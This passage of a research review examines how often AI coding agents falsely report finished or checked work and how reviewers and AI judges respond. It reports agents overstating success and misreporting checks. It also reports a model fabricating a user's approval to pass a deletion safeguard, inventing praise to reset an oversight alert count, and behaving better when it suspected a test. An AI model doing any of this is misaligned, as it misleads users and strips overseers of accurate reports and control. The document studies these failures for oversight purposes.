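The main advantage of code is that reviewers can run it instead of judging the AI's process from its words alone, which can be extremely difficult. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes a deliberately hard test in which ten volunteers read pairs of AI sessions and judged whether the AI had followed instructions about how to work. They agreed with one another barely more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). By majority vote, they recognized none of the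 15 responses in which the AI had complied.

Most code experiments have made little use of reviewers' ability to run the code. Gao's participants read code on a web page. One, who had decided to trust the AI mostly on a gut feeling, wrote, "I'd like to run the code and test it". Tufano's participants could run every program and its tests, yet those without an AI review found only half of the seeded errors. Between 64% and 78% of those errors, depending on the programming language, were problems such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, which running a program seldom reveals. In the formula from the second section, running the code lowers k, the effort of a check, but d, the chance of finding the fault, can still be small.

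Tests can also give reviewers false assurance. Spadini and colleagues showed participants the test code alongside the change and later asked why they had missed errors. Some had assumed the tests covered all the unusual cases, and others said the tests had led them to forget one. Those developers could have read the tests and noticed the gap, but someone who sees only "all tests pass" doesn't know which cases the tests cover.

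## How often AI reports of finished and checked work are wrong

Believing an agent's work report does harm only when the report contains claims that are false or that the agent's actions don't support. Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens in everyday use, with a sample of 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that developers chose to share. They found at least one such claim in 162 reports, which is the 37.24% given in the first section. With a sample of this size, chance could put the figure about 4.5 percentage points too high or too low.

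### How the researchers judged 435 reports

Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took one complete report from each of the 467 that had one. They dropped 16 reports as out of scope and another 16 because they could not decide whether they were in scope. One researcher then compared the claims in each remaining report with the conversation and the tool records up to that point, and a second verified the judgments.

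The researchers counted a claim as faithful if the records supported all of it, including the conditions and the version of the code it referred to. They counted it as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond them in an identifiable way. The lack of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful. For example, the researchers accepted an agent's claim that installing packages had created a certain file. Nobody had looked for the file afterward, but it was absent before the installation, which succeeded and normally creates it. They rejected another agent's claim to have built a list with "infinite scroll" because the list had a "Load more" button. They left a claim undecided if the evidence was missing.

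The 37% includes both minor and serious errors. One report had a miscount that left the rest of its comparison usable, while in others the AI reported fixes that did not work. The figure may also be too low, since some undecided claims could be false and the researchers may have missed other false claims.

Of the 162 affected reports, 62 had one unfaithful claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. Yang and colleagues don't give the share of all claims that were unfaithful, but the accuracy scores they publish for an automated detector imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims in its test were unfaithful, or roughly a fifth. Those claims came from 409 reports, an average of nearly six per report. The unfaithful ones are concentrated in a minority of reports, partly because long reports have more claims, whereas random scattering would put at least one in almost three quarters of reports.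 A reviewer who has caught one unfaithful claim in a report therefore has good reason to check the others.

The sample comes from public projects whose developers opted into logging and are probably earlier adopters than most. Abandoned sessions may have left no log, so the worst failures could be missing. Yang and colleagues therefore present their figure as a description of these reports, not as an estimate for coding agents in general.

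### How often developers object

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted only problems that a developer complained about during the session. They had the language model GPT-5.4 search 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects for such problems, then used a second pass to discard any that the conversation did not support, which left 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

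Inaccurate self-reporting, in which an agent misstates the status of its own work, was part of 22.58% of these problems. Typically, the agent announced success too early. In more than a quarter of the cases, it also reported that it had met a condition set by the developer despite visible evidence that it hadn't.

That comes to about 3,640 inaccurate self-reports, so developers complained about one in at most 18% of sessions. Yang and colleagues checked only one report per session and found an unfaithful claim in 37% of those reports. The two studies cover partly different sessions, but the gap suggests that most false claims draw no written objection. Some are too trivial to mention, and developers may fix the consequences of others without commenting. The rest presumably go unnoticed, and the logs can't show how many.

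Tang and colleagues describe a session in which a developer asked an agent to verify "task 211" again, item by item, and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that it had done a full review, including "executable verification", and that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried to add an IP address and got an error because the database lacked a column that the feature needed. One case can't establish how often this happens, and the conversation doesn't reveal whether the agent ran anything. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause of about 48% of inaccurate self-reports.

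### Whether the problem is growing

The share of problems that involved inaccurate self-reporting rose between February 2025 and April 2026. Yang and colleagues cite this as a sign that unfaithful reporting is a growing concern. Tang and colleagues suspect that training rewards working code more than accurate reporting.

The total number of problems per developer message fell over the same period, so false reports did not necessarily become more frequent as their share rose. Their share would also rise if they declined more slowly than faulty code.

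Running agents from the command line instead of inside a code editor also became more common toward the end of the period. Developers tend to hand over larger tasks on the command line, and inaccurate self-reporting makes up a larger share of the problems there (26.66%, compared with 20.36% in editors). When Tang and colleagues analyzed the two groups separately, the share still rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. Some of the overall rise therefore probably comes from the move to the command line.

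These shares can also mislead about how often inaccurate self-reports occur. Editor sessions had about 13 problems per 100 developer messages and command-line sessions about 5. Multiplying these rates by the shares gives roughly 2.7 inaccurate self-reports per 100 messages in editors and 1.4 on the command line, so command-line sessions had about half as many despite their larger share. This doesn't show that command-line agents are more accurate, since they do more work per message and their users see less of it.

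Neither study covers the models in use at the end of 2026. The sessions Tang and colleagues took from SWE-chat date from January to April 2026, and about 95% of the responses with a recorded model came from Anthropic's Claude models.

### What the false claims were about

To find out what agents get wrong, Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of the inaccurate self-reports that Tang and colleagues had identified. They kept those in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error, leaving 395 claims. For 339 of these, the records showed what had happened. Two researchers sorted those claims independently and agreed well (average kappa of 0.757).

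| What was wrong with the claim | Claims | Share of 339 |
|---|---|---|
| **Overstated success** | **235** | **69.3%** |
| Part of the work was missing or still faulty | 110 | 32.4% |
| The work failed under a condition the claim covered | 71 | 20.9% |
| An intermediate result served as proof that the whole thing worked | 56 | 16.5% |
| **Misreported observations** | **45** | **13.3%** |
| Outcome of a check | 21 | 6.2% |
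| Whether or when an action happened, or what it changed | 13 | 3.8% |
| A number | 11 | 3.2% |
| **Faulty technical explanation** | **42** | **12.4%** |
| **Evidence from the wrong source, object or version** | **28** | **8.3%** |

Some claims have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

Misreported actions and check outcomes together make up about 10% of the claims. Reporting a test that was never run, the simplest form of performed checking, would normally count as a misreported action, so it seems to be rare among the errors that agents admitted. Agents far more often did real work and then overstated it.

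For example, one developer wanted a web page to use dropdown menus. The agent changed a form, confirmed that the program still built, and announced "All changes are in place", but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used text boxes. In another case, an agent had to make sure that database tables kept their indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests of the indexes passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete", but for one kind of table the code stopped before the step that restored the indexes. In both cases, the passing checks were limited evidence for the report, and a reviewer could have rerun them all and got the same results.

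The agent treated an intermediate result as proof in the case of the plugin from the first section, which hung after passing a test with a mock client. The test could find a fault in the plugin's startup code, but it did not use the real services of OpenCode, the coding program the plugin belonged to, so it could not show whether the plugin would start with them. The agent wrote that the plugin "should start normally" and asked the user to try again. Although "should" left some room for doubt, the agent also gave an unqualified assurance that startup would not hang. Yang and colleagues suggest that it should have reported the 19-millisecond test with the mock client and added that startup in OpenCode was still unchecked. The user would still have tried again, but would have known that the attempt was a test.

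The "All clean" report, also from the first section, went wrong at an earlier step. The agent kept only one line of the code scanner's output, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." Its filter would have removed any error messages printed with that line, which is easy to read as a clean result. The plugin test had passed, but here the agent had no verdict from the scan to report. The agent had also successfully run a build and a check of the program's translations, which probably made "All clean" more believable. Yang and colleagues point out that printing the filtered line next to the claim would have exposed the gap between them.

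All these shares describe errors that a user noticed and an agent admitted, which probably inflates the share of overstated success. Users discover that a feature doesn't work by trying it, but they have to search the log to discover that an agent never ran a test, and they have little reason to search if the code works. If users were four times as likely to notice overstated success as a misreported action or check, the true ratio between the two would be about 1.7 to 1, compared with 7 to 1 in the table. Leaving out the 56 claims that the researchers could not classify adds a smaller distortion, because it favors errors with good records. The 435 sampled reports avoid the first problem because they were not selected through user complaints, but Yang and colleagues give only the number of unfaithful claims in those reports, not their types.

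### What a false claim costs once a user objects

Yang and colleagues also followed 286 cases after users challenged a report. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes. Long cases raise these averages. The medians were three turns and about five and a half minutes, while one in ten cases took more than 32 minutes.

The minutes cover the time the agent spent responding and running tools. They leave out the user's time reading, testing and typing, so they understate the burden on people. But they also include work that an honest report would not have avoided. In the opening case of the first section, for example, the agent still had to push its changes to the contributor's copy of the project, whatever it had reported.

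False claims can also spread into other records. One agent created four task files and reported that the number of pending tasks had gone from 6 to 14. When the user asked how that was possible, the agent recounted and found 10. It had already written the wrong total into the project's status file, so it had to correct the file through a pull request. Another agent relying on that file to continue the work would have started with the wrong number.

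Users were often annoyed. A language model labeled the emotions in 849 of their messages, and the researchers reviewed the labels. They classed 40.28% of these messages as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. The share was still 30.71% without each user's first objection. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the false report, because in many of these cases the software was also broken, which is annoying by itself.

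By the second section's formula, these time losses would justify only very quick checks. If a reviewer is 82% sure of the work, a check finds 80% of faults and each accepted fault loses 12.71 minutes, the check is worth making only if it takes less than two minutes. But these losses come from errors that users caught while the agent was still at hand. A false claim discovered after a release, or in someone else's work, could do far more harm, and neither study followed claims for that long.

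### Completion claims on failed tasks

The likelihood ratio from the second section depends on how often a claim accompanies incorrect work. The 37% figure doesn't measure this, because Yang and colleagues judged the reports, not the code. Advani comes closer with results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated personal apps. The apps' databases show whether an agent succeeded, regardless of what it wrote.

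Agents that explicitly signal when they have finished claimed completion in 75.8% of their failures. Even if they had also claimed completion on every task they got right, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.32 (1/0.758). A reviewer who was 80% confident before reading such a claim should be at most 84% confident afterward. "Done" from these agents is nearly as weak as evidence as "tests pass" in the second section's example, where 85% of faulty work carried the claim.

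Some of the agents looked up information in the apps, changed nothing, and then reported the task as complete. False claims of completion were more common on easier tasks, because agents stopped after very little exploration. Reviewers may be inclined to take an agent's word on simple jobs and save their attention for hard ones, which this result suggests is risky. AppWorld tests only bare claims of completion. A specific statement such as "all 42 login tests pass" could be much better evidence, but nobody seems to have published how often such statements are false.

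### A developer's own measurements

AI companies can test their models before release and monitor how their own staff use them, but the measurements here all concern Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that the model falsely claims to have completed tasks less often than earlier Claude models. The result comes from an automated audit, in which software puts the model through many test scenarios. The audit ranks models against each other, so its result can't be compared with the 37% from real sessions.

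Despite this improvement, the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When it judged the harm to be low, it more often followed instructions to state something it knew to be false.

Digital Applied (2026), a technology vendor's blog, cites a more precise figure from the card for the previous model, Claude Fable 5. On a test of whether a model summarizes its own coding work honestly, 4.6% of Fable 5's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. A rate as high as 65% suggests that the test uses situations that encourage dishonest summaries, so neither figure is likely to match everyday work. The drop is still large enough to suggest that newer models report their work more accurately, at least in tests.

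Models may behave differently under test, though. Anthropic estimates from a model's internal activity how often the model treats an audit scenario as a test and lets that affect its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the estimates as 35% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for its successor, Mythos 5.2. The essay mainly criticizes Anthropic for not estimating how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. If models report more carefully when they suspect a test, part of the drop in false completion claims would disappear in ordinary use.

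A small experiment gives some reason for concern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a coding task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment measured cheating rather than false reporting and used one unusual task, and peralice describes the work as very tentative.

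### Individual cases

Several published cases involve more serious misreporting than saying work is finished before it is. They show that such misreporting happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's sessions found two cases in which Fable 5.1 invented evidence that a human had been paying attention. In the first, the model was trying to delete something to free computing power for an experiment, and a safeguard required the user's explicit approval. The model met the requirement by quoting an approval that the user had never written. In the second, its task was to count how many alerts in a row had gone without a human response. It reported that a user, whose name it had made up, had praised its work, and it reset the count to zero. Anthropic's monitoring system flagged the broader categories of behavior that include these cases in fewer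 than 0.01% and 0.001% of the model's responses. Most of those responses contain no report of finished work, so the percentages are little help in estimating how many work reports are false.

The previous model's card also discussed failures in everyday use at the company. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of that discussion, describes 886 real sessions and five detailed cases. Its examples include the model skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

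In the last case, a false account nearly misled an expert who was looking for cheating. When peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a set of tasks that give models a chance to cheat, the automatic grader flagged a few of its solutions. After skimming the flagged attempts, peralice suspected that the grader had bugs, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded legitimate. On a closer look, peralice found that the grader was right, because the numbers in the descriptions differed from those in the code and the difference changed what the solutions did.

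## What reviewers of AI-written code say and what they do

More than a third of the work reports sampled from real projects contained a false or unsupported claim, so reviewers have good reason to discount them, and most say they do. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 52.7% of the 239 practitioners reported high or very high initial trust in human-authored pull requests, compared with 15.5% for AI-authored ones. For AI-authored changes, 61.1% said they require more evidence, 27.6% about the same and 11.3% less. Yet in the largest study that follows individual reviewers over time, reviewers approved agents' changes more often as they gained experience.

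### What reviewers say convinces them

Rahman and colleagues also asked what most often convinces practitioners that they have checked a change enough to approve it.

| What most often settles approval | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| The reviewer can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| An explanation from the author, or from the person who prompted the AI | 15.9% | 8.8% |

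The first two differences are statistically significant and the third is not. If part of a change was probably right but respondents couldn't verify it in time, 43.9% said they would block the change if an AI wrote it, and 19.4% if a human did.

These answers suggest that respondents give less weight to "all tests pass" when an AI says it. Still, 65.0% run or inspect tests to check difficult logic in AI-authored changes, compared with 52.1% for human-authored ones. They seem to use tests to look for faults but hesitate to treat them as proof. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." But only 25 of the 158 people who described AI-authored changes as harder to approve mentioned weak or misleading evidence, while 64 mentioned code that missed the project's context.

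The survey may exaggerate the contrast. Each question about human-authored changes appeared just before the matching question about AI-authored ones, which invites people to give different answers. Reviewers may also describe themselves as more careful than they are. Even so, half named the same deciding evidence for both, and they reported using about as many kinds of check for AI-authored changes (2.90 on average) as for human-authored ones (3.03). *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which also reports on 239 practitioners, found that AI authorship alone was not a reason to reject a change. Respondents were willing to spend time on an AI-authored change if it was limited in scope, suited the project and had a person who would take responsibility for it.

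*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that even careful developers take shortcuts in review. About half said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up, and 50% that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Many know that agents' reports can be wrong, since 41% often see agents claim to have finished when parts are missing or broken. Only 20% said they log or audit what agents do, so probably most don't routinely compare an agent's report with the record of commands it ran.

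Agents also ask for permission during a task, for example to run a command or read a sensitive file. Among developers who carefully review code, 61% often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance, so careful code reviewers don't seem to be much more careful about approving actions.

Developers who knew about the risks didn't report more caution either. Among those aware of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness probably doesn't make people careless, because developers who hand over more of their work may both see more problems and face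 more requests. Approving a familiar, harmless command quickly can also be sensible. All of this is self-reported by the 203 people whose answers passed screening, out of 583 submissions.

### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined what reviewers did, using AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents submitted to projects on GitHub. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests and who together wrote 11,429 reviews in the first seven months of 2025.

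| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose by a smaller amount between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%, and this rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. Among the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

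The approval rate here is a share of reviews, not of pull requests. In the first tenth, about 61% of reviews only commented, without approving the change or asking for changes. A pull request that gets two rounds of comments and then an approval counts as one approval in three reviews. If later pull requests needed only one round of comments, the approval rate would rise to one in two, even if reviewers eventually accepted the same share of pull requests.

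Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which reviewers inspect less after a series of good experiences. The alternative is justified learning, in which reviewers trust agents' code more because they have found that it is usually sound. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as deeply. Instead, comments fell by 22%, and reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.556).

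This argument is weaker than it looks, because reviewers usually have less to say about a change they approve. The share of non-approving reviews fell from 72.1% to 57.6%. If approving reviews contained no comments on specific lines, and non-approving reviews contained as many as before, that shift alone would cut comments per review by 20%, almost the whole observed decline. Some approving reviews contain comments, so the real contribution is smaller. Still, comments would fall under either explanation, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults writes fewer comments.

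The time to review is also a poor guide to how carefully reviewers read the code. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes the time the request waited in a queue. Nobody measured how long reviewers spent reading.

Yu and colleagues also tried to rule out explanations other than a change in reviewers' attitude to agents. In the same projects, approval of human-authored pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The typical size of agents' changes stayed about the same, so reviewing them did not get easier in that respect. In a statistical model for each reviewer, approval rose with the number of agents' changes the person had already reviewed and hardly at all with the date. If the agents' code had improved, the date should have mattered more.

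The last test can't establish much, because a reviewer's twentieth review always comes later than the first, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. Experience could also improve the code itself, if reviewers learn to give agents clearer instructions or more suitable tasks. Many reviewers can do this because they call on the agents themselves. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the developer who had called on the agent was the only person to examine them.

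The main gap is that the data contain no measure of code quality, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose, for example, that a reviewer accepts 60% of an agent's correct changes and 20% of its wrong ones, and that 60% of the changes are correct. The acceptance rate can then rise from 44% to 52% in two very different ways.

| | At first | Better code, same reviewer | Same code, laxer reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
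| Changes that are correct | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Correct changes accepted | 60% | 60% | 68% |
| Wrong changes accepted | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| All changes accepted | 44% | 52% | 52% |
| Accepted changes that are wrong | 18% | 8% | 22% |

In the middle case, reviewers approve less faulty code than before, and in the last case they approve more. Approval rates look the same in both, so to tell the cases apart, researchers would have to count how many approved changes later needed repair.

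Agarwal and colleagues found an apparently opposite trend in their sample of GitHub projects. The share of merged agent changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human-authored changes. They describe this as the opposite of habituation. Both findings can be true, however, because more changes may get a review while regular reviewers examine each one more superficially. The periods they cover also barely overlap.

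Agarwal and colleagues warn that such trends can reverse when researchers make different but equally defensible choices. For example, independent review is more common for agents' changes than for human ones if researchers count the developer who called on the agent as an independent reviewer, but less common if they count that developer as an author checking their own work.

### When the description doesn't match the code

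Reviewers can catch an agent's false claim when its description of a pull request doesn't match the code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for such mismatches in 23,247 pull requests from the AIDev dataset. They scored each description on whether its length suited the amount of changed code, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording suited the type of task. By this score, 406 descriptions (1.7%) clearly mismatched the code. Reviewers accepted 28.3% of these pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others.

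Reviewers may have rejected many of these pull requests because the work was visibly unfinished, so the difference is weak evidence that they usually notice when a convincing description is false. GitHub Copilot produced 234 of the 406, and reviewers accepted only eight of those. To spot mismatches, Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for pull requests that contain no changes, labels that mean "work in progress", and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

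When Copilot's pull requests are excluded, reviewers accepted about 62% of the mismatched pull requests, compared with about 83% of the same agents' other pull requests, weighted to match. This reduces the gap from 52 points to about 20. Gong and colleagues also found that mismatched pull requests received fewer reviews (0.42 on average, against 0.74) and fewer comments (0.37 against 0.64). Reviewers who found a contradiction between the description and the code would probably have mentioned it at least some of the time, so the low number of comments is consistent with reviewers closing many of these requests without much scrutiny.

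Gong and colleagues still found the association with rejection after controlling for the size of the change, the number of files, the type of task and the agent, but they did not control for whether the work was finished. The best sign that reviewers noticed something comes from OpenAI's Codex. Reviewers accepted 62.5% of its mismatched pull requests and 87.2% of the rest, and the accepted mismatched ones took an average of 38.6 hours to merge, against 5.7 for the other accepted ones. But most of the inconsistent Codex descriptions that the researchers classified by hand left out significant changes or contained generic text. Few claimed changes that weren't there, so this result is weak evidence of whether reviewers catch exaggerated claims.

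Errors in the score don't explain the gap between the 1.7% and the 37% found for work reports. In a hand-checked sample, about 74% of the flagged descriptions were real mismatches, and the score flagged about 55% of all real mismatches. If those rates held everywhere, the corrected figure would be only about 2.4%.

The two figures measure different things. Gong and colleagues looked for clear mismatches between a description and the changed code. Yang and colleagues also checked claims against the log of commands, and counted a report as faulty if even one claim failed. Suppose an agent changes a login page, adds a test file and writes "all tests pass" without running anything. The first method would find no fault because the description matches the code, but the second would catch the false claim when someone looked for the test command in the log. Developers may also correct false statements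 during a session, before anyone opens a pull request. The 1.7% is therefore not evidence that agents' claims of having checked are nearly always true.

### Tests, explanations and merge decisions

In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) found that reviewers were less likely to merge AI-written changes that included test code. One might expect the opposite if evidence of checking made reviewers more willing to accept AI-written code. The study covered 675 pull requests from AIDev and allowed for the size of the change, the project's habits and the submitter's history. The odds of merging were about half as high for changes with tests (an odds ratio of 0.51). If reviewers merged 60% of comparable changes without tests, they would merge about 43% of those with tests. Changes with tests also took longer to review.

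Rabbi and colleagues suggest that AI-written tests may be noisy or unconvincing, which would fit the doubts in the survey by Rahman and colleagues. Alternatively, agents may add tests mostly to difficult or risky changes, which reviewers would reject more often anyway. In that case, reviewers might have merged even fewer of these changes without the tests. The size of a change is a poor measure of its risk, especially in security, where a few lines can do great damage. The correlation makes it unlikely that tests reliably win approval for AI-written security changes, but it can't show how reviewers would treat the same change with and without tests.

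More informative commit messages (the notes saved with each step of the work) weren't associated with more acceptance either. Among messages that stated both what changed and why, 45.6% belonged to merged pull requests, compared with 58.0% of the other messages. Much of this difference comes from which agent wrote them, because Codex's messages mostly lacked one or both of these elements and most of its changes were merged. Results within individual agents were mixed. Messages with both elements were clearly less likely than other messages to belong to merged pull requests for Devin, and somewhat more likely for Codex.

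Reviewers of human-written code seem to behave similarly. Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, analyzed about 80,000 pull requests from a collection that ends in 2019. The odds of merging were 12% to 21% higher when the description explained the code, but about the same whether or not it explained how the developer had tested the change. Developers may describe their tests mainly when they expect doubts, so such descriptions could still have an effect, but the result is no evidence that a written account of testing is an easy way to get code accepted.

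The study of security changes also allows a rough check on whether reviewers told good changes from bad ones. Rabbi and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known security weaknesses, on each project before and after the change. By their figures, Semgrep gave new warnings for about 14% of the merged changes and 13% of the rejected ones. Of the changes they decided on, reviewers merged about 64% of those with a new warning and 61% of those without one. That is a discrimination of about zero on the scale from the first section.

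This is a harsh test, because a warning doesn't prove there is a real weakness, and reviewers also reject code for reasons unrelated to security. Only 80 of the decided changes had a warning, so the true acceptance rate for those changes could have been anywhere from 9 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than for the others. Still, these figures give no sign that reviewers were more cautious with the changes that most needed it.

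### When people question an AI's answer

Studies of pull requests show the final decision but little of what prompted a reviewer to look more closely. Chat logs give some idea, because users often object or ask for evidence in their next message. Biswas and Lin used a language model to sort 489,283 exchanges. Of the 368,644 with a checkable answer, users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% and moved on in the rest.

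Hedged wording made little difference. When an answer expressed uncertainty, requests for evidence were about 10% more common relative to moving on, and disputes about 4%. When the assistant suggested checking, both were nearly a quarter more common. Both were also more common when an answer appealed to authority or presented a statement as documented or supported.

The user's task, the kind of request and how far the conversation had gone predicted the reaction better than the features of the answer did, though neither predicted it well. Their AUC scores were 0.59 and 0.55 respectively, where 0.5 is guessing. Questioning was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most skeptical tenth of the longer ones, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. Conversations about technical help were more than twice as likely to be in this group as conversations about writing.

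Wu and colleagues found a similar concentration among developers. They asked how independently people let agents work on 11 activities, such as planning, testing and documentation. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. An average across reviewers can therefore obscure the difference between those who check nearly everything and those who check very little.

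The chat logs don't show checks that users made outside the chat, which matters for code. Biswas and Lin counted a user as accepting an answer if the next message raised no question or objection, but that user may have run the code or searched the web before replying. The language model's labels are also uncertain. One person confirmed about nine in ten of the requests for evidence and disputes that the model identified, but nobody measured how many it missed.

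### Why doubt and rising approval can go together

Reviewers can start with little trust in agents and still come to approve more of their changes. Early in 2025, the reviewers Yu and colleagues studied approved agents' changes less often than human ones, as the survey answers would suggest, but by June they approved them more often. Rahman and colleagues asked about initial trust, before a close look at the code, whereas an approval comes after whatever checking the reviewer has done. A reviewer who demands more evidence will also approve more changes if agents start to supply it.

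Reviewers may also mean what they say but lack the time to act on it. That would explain why many developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they reviewed carefully but sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand. Practitioners describe the same pressure in the blog posts and forum threads that Agarwal and colleagues analyzed. Some write that a heavy load leads to approval without real review, or that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Others say that agents have made them more suspicious, including one who reads every line "like it's a puzzle". These are opinions, some from companies that sell review tools, but they suggest that the same agents can make one reviewer laxer and another stricter.

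The surveys and the records also cover different people at different times. Rahman and colleagues found that respondents who had reviewed more AI-authored changes reported a slightly smaller gap in trust, which would be consistent with the rising approval, but the relationship was so weak that it could be due to chance. They invited 516 reviewers from AIDev, the same collection that Yu and colleagues used, so some people may appear in both studies. Because the survey was anonymous, nobody can compare what those people said with what they approved.

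## AI systems as reviewers, and what training rewards

A reviewer who is short of time can ask another AI system to check an agent's work. These AI judges are language models that read a record of the work and decide whether it succeeded, and they are cheap enough to run on every task. AI companies also use them to grade models during training. If confident reports sway the judges, false claims could get past review and earn rewards in training, which would make such claims more common.

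### Judges that read an agent's transcript

Advani tested AI judges on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests for a simulated airline, shop and phone company. As in AppWorld, a database shows whether the agent did what the customer wanted. Five language models read up to 295 transcripts and judged whether the agent had completed the task. They were poor at distinguishing real successes from false ones, in which the agent had failed but claimed to have finished. The best AUC was 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. It made little difference to give the judges a checklist, or to give three of them the benchmark's description of what the agent should have done. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached about 0.83 on new tasks, so the transcripts did contain usable clues.

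Advani blames confident closing language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated tasks 0.27 to 0.36 more complete when the agent's last message claimed success than when it admitted failure. But an admission of failure is good evidence that the agent failed, so a careful judge would also rate those tasks lower. Even when the judges saw only the customer's requests and the output of the agent's tools, they recognized admitted failures more easily than failures the agent had claimed as successes, so the agent's wording can't be the whole cause.

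Two other results are more informative about wording. Removing the agent's final message raised the average AUC of the five judges from 0.53 to 0.56. In a preliminary test, Advani also rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, which flipped roughly 20% to 25% of the verdicts. The agent's actions stayed the same, so this is close to the experiment that nobody seems to have run on people. However, the rewriting removed a true admission and added a false claim at the same time.

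Advani also reports that judges failed on AppWorld, where they saw only a list of the agent's actions and the best AUC was 0.54. This result is less informative than it seems, because the agents had failed all 200 tasks in that test and the AUC measured whether judges could tell false successes from admitted failures. A perfect judge would have rejected all 200 with equal confidence and scored 0.5.

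The five judges include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are old by late 2026 standards. A detector that Yang and colleagues built with the newer GPT-6 Astra did much better by comparing claims with records. Confident language also has limits. In a test by Zheng and others, which Yang and colleagues cite, fixed, persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons with a version of GPT-4.

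### Comparing an AI judge with a fixed rule

In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) tried to measure whether pull requests contain evidence of checking that fits the change. They looked for four kinds of evidence. A language model, Qwen3 32B, judged three of them from the description and the code. A fixed rule decided the fourth, whether a change to the code's logic had a matching unit test (a test of one small piece of code). The rule used only the changed files and the names of existing tests, so the wording of the description couldn't affect the result.

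Dautovi and Wu compared 1,454 agent-authored pull requests from AIDev with human-authored ones from the same projects and about the same time. The instrument found more evidence in the agents' pull requests, contrary to what Dautovi and Wu had expected. The table shows how many percentage points more often it found matching evidence for agents than for humans, where that evidence was relevant. The adjusted figures account for the size of the change and whether it linked to an issue (a description of the problem to solve). The first adjustment also accounts for whether the change included tests.

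| Evidence | Decided by | Agents' lead | Adjusted | Adjusted, ignoring tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change meets a stated requirement | Model | 16.8 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| A test covers the whole system | Model | 18.0 | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| A test covers the connections between parts | Model | 16.3 | 10.8 | 13.0 |
| A unit test matches the changed code | Rule | 6.1 | −1.2 | 3.1 |

The average lead was 2.8 times as large when the model judged as when the rule did. After either adjustment, only the model's lead was outside the range expected by chance. Dautovi and Wu conclude that the model's verdicts partly reflect how a pull request is presented.

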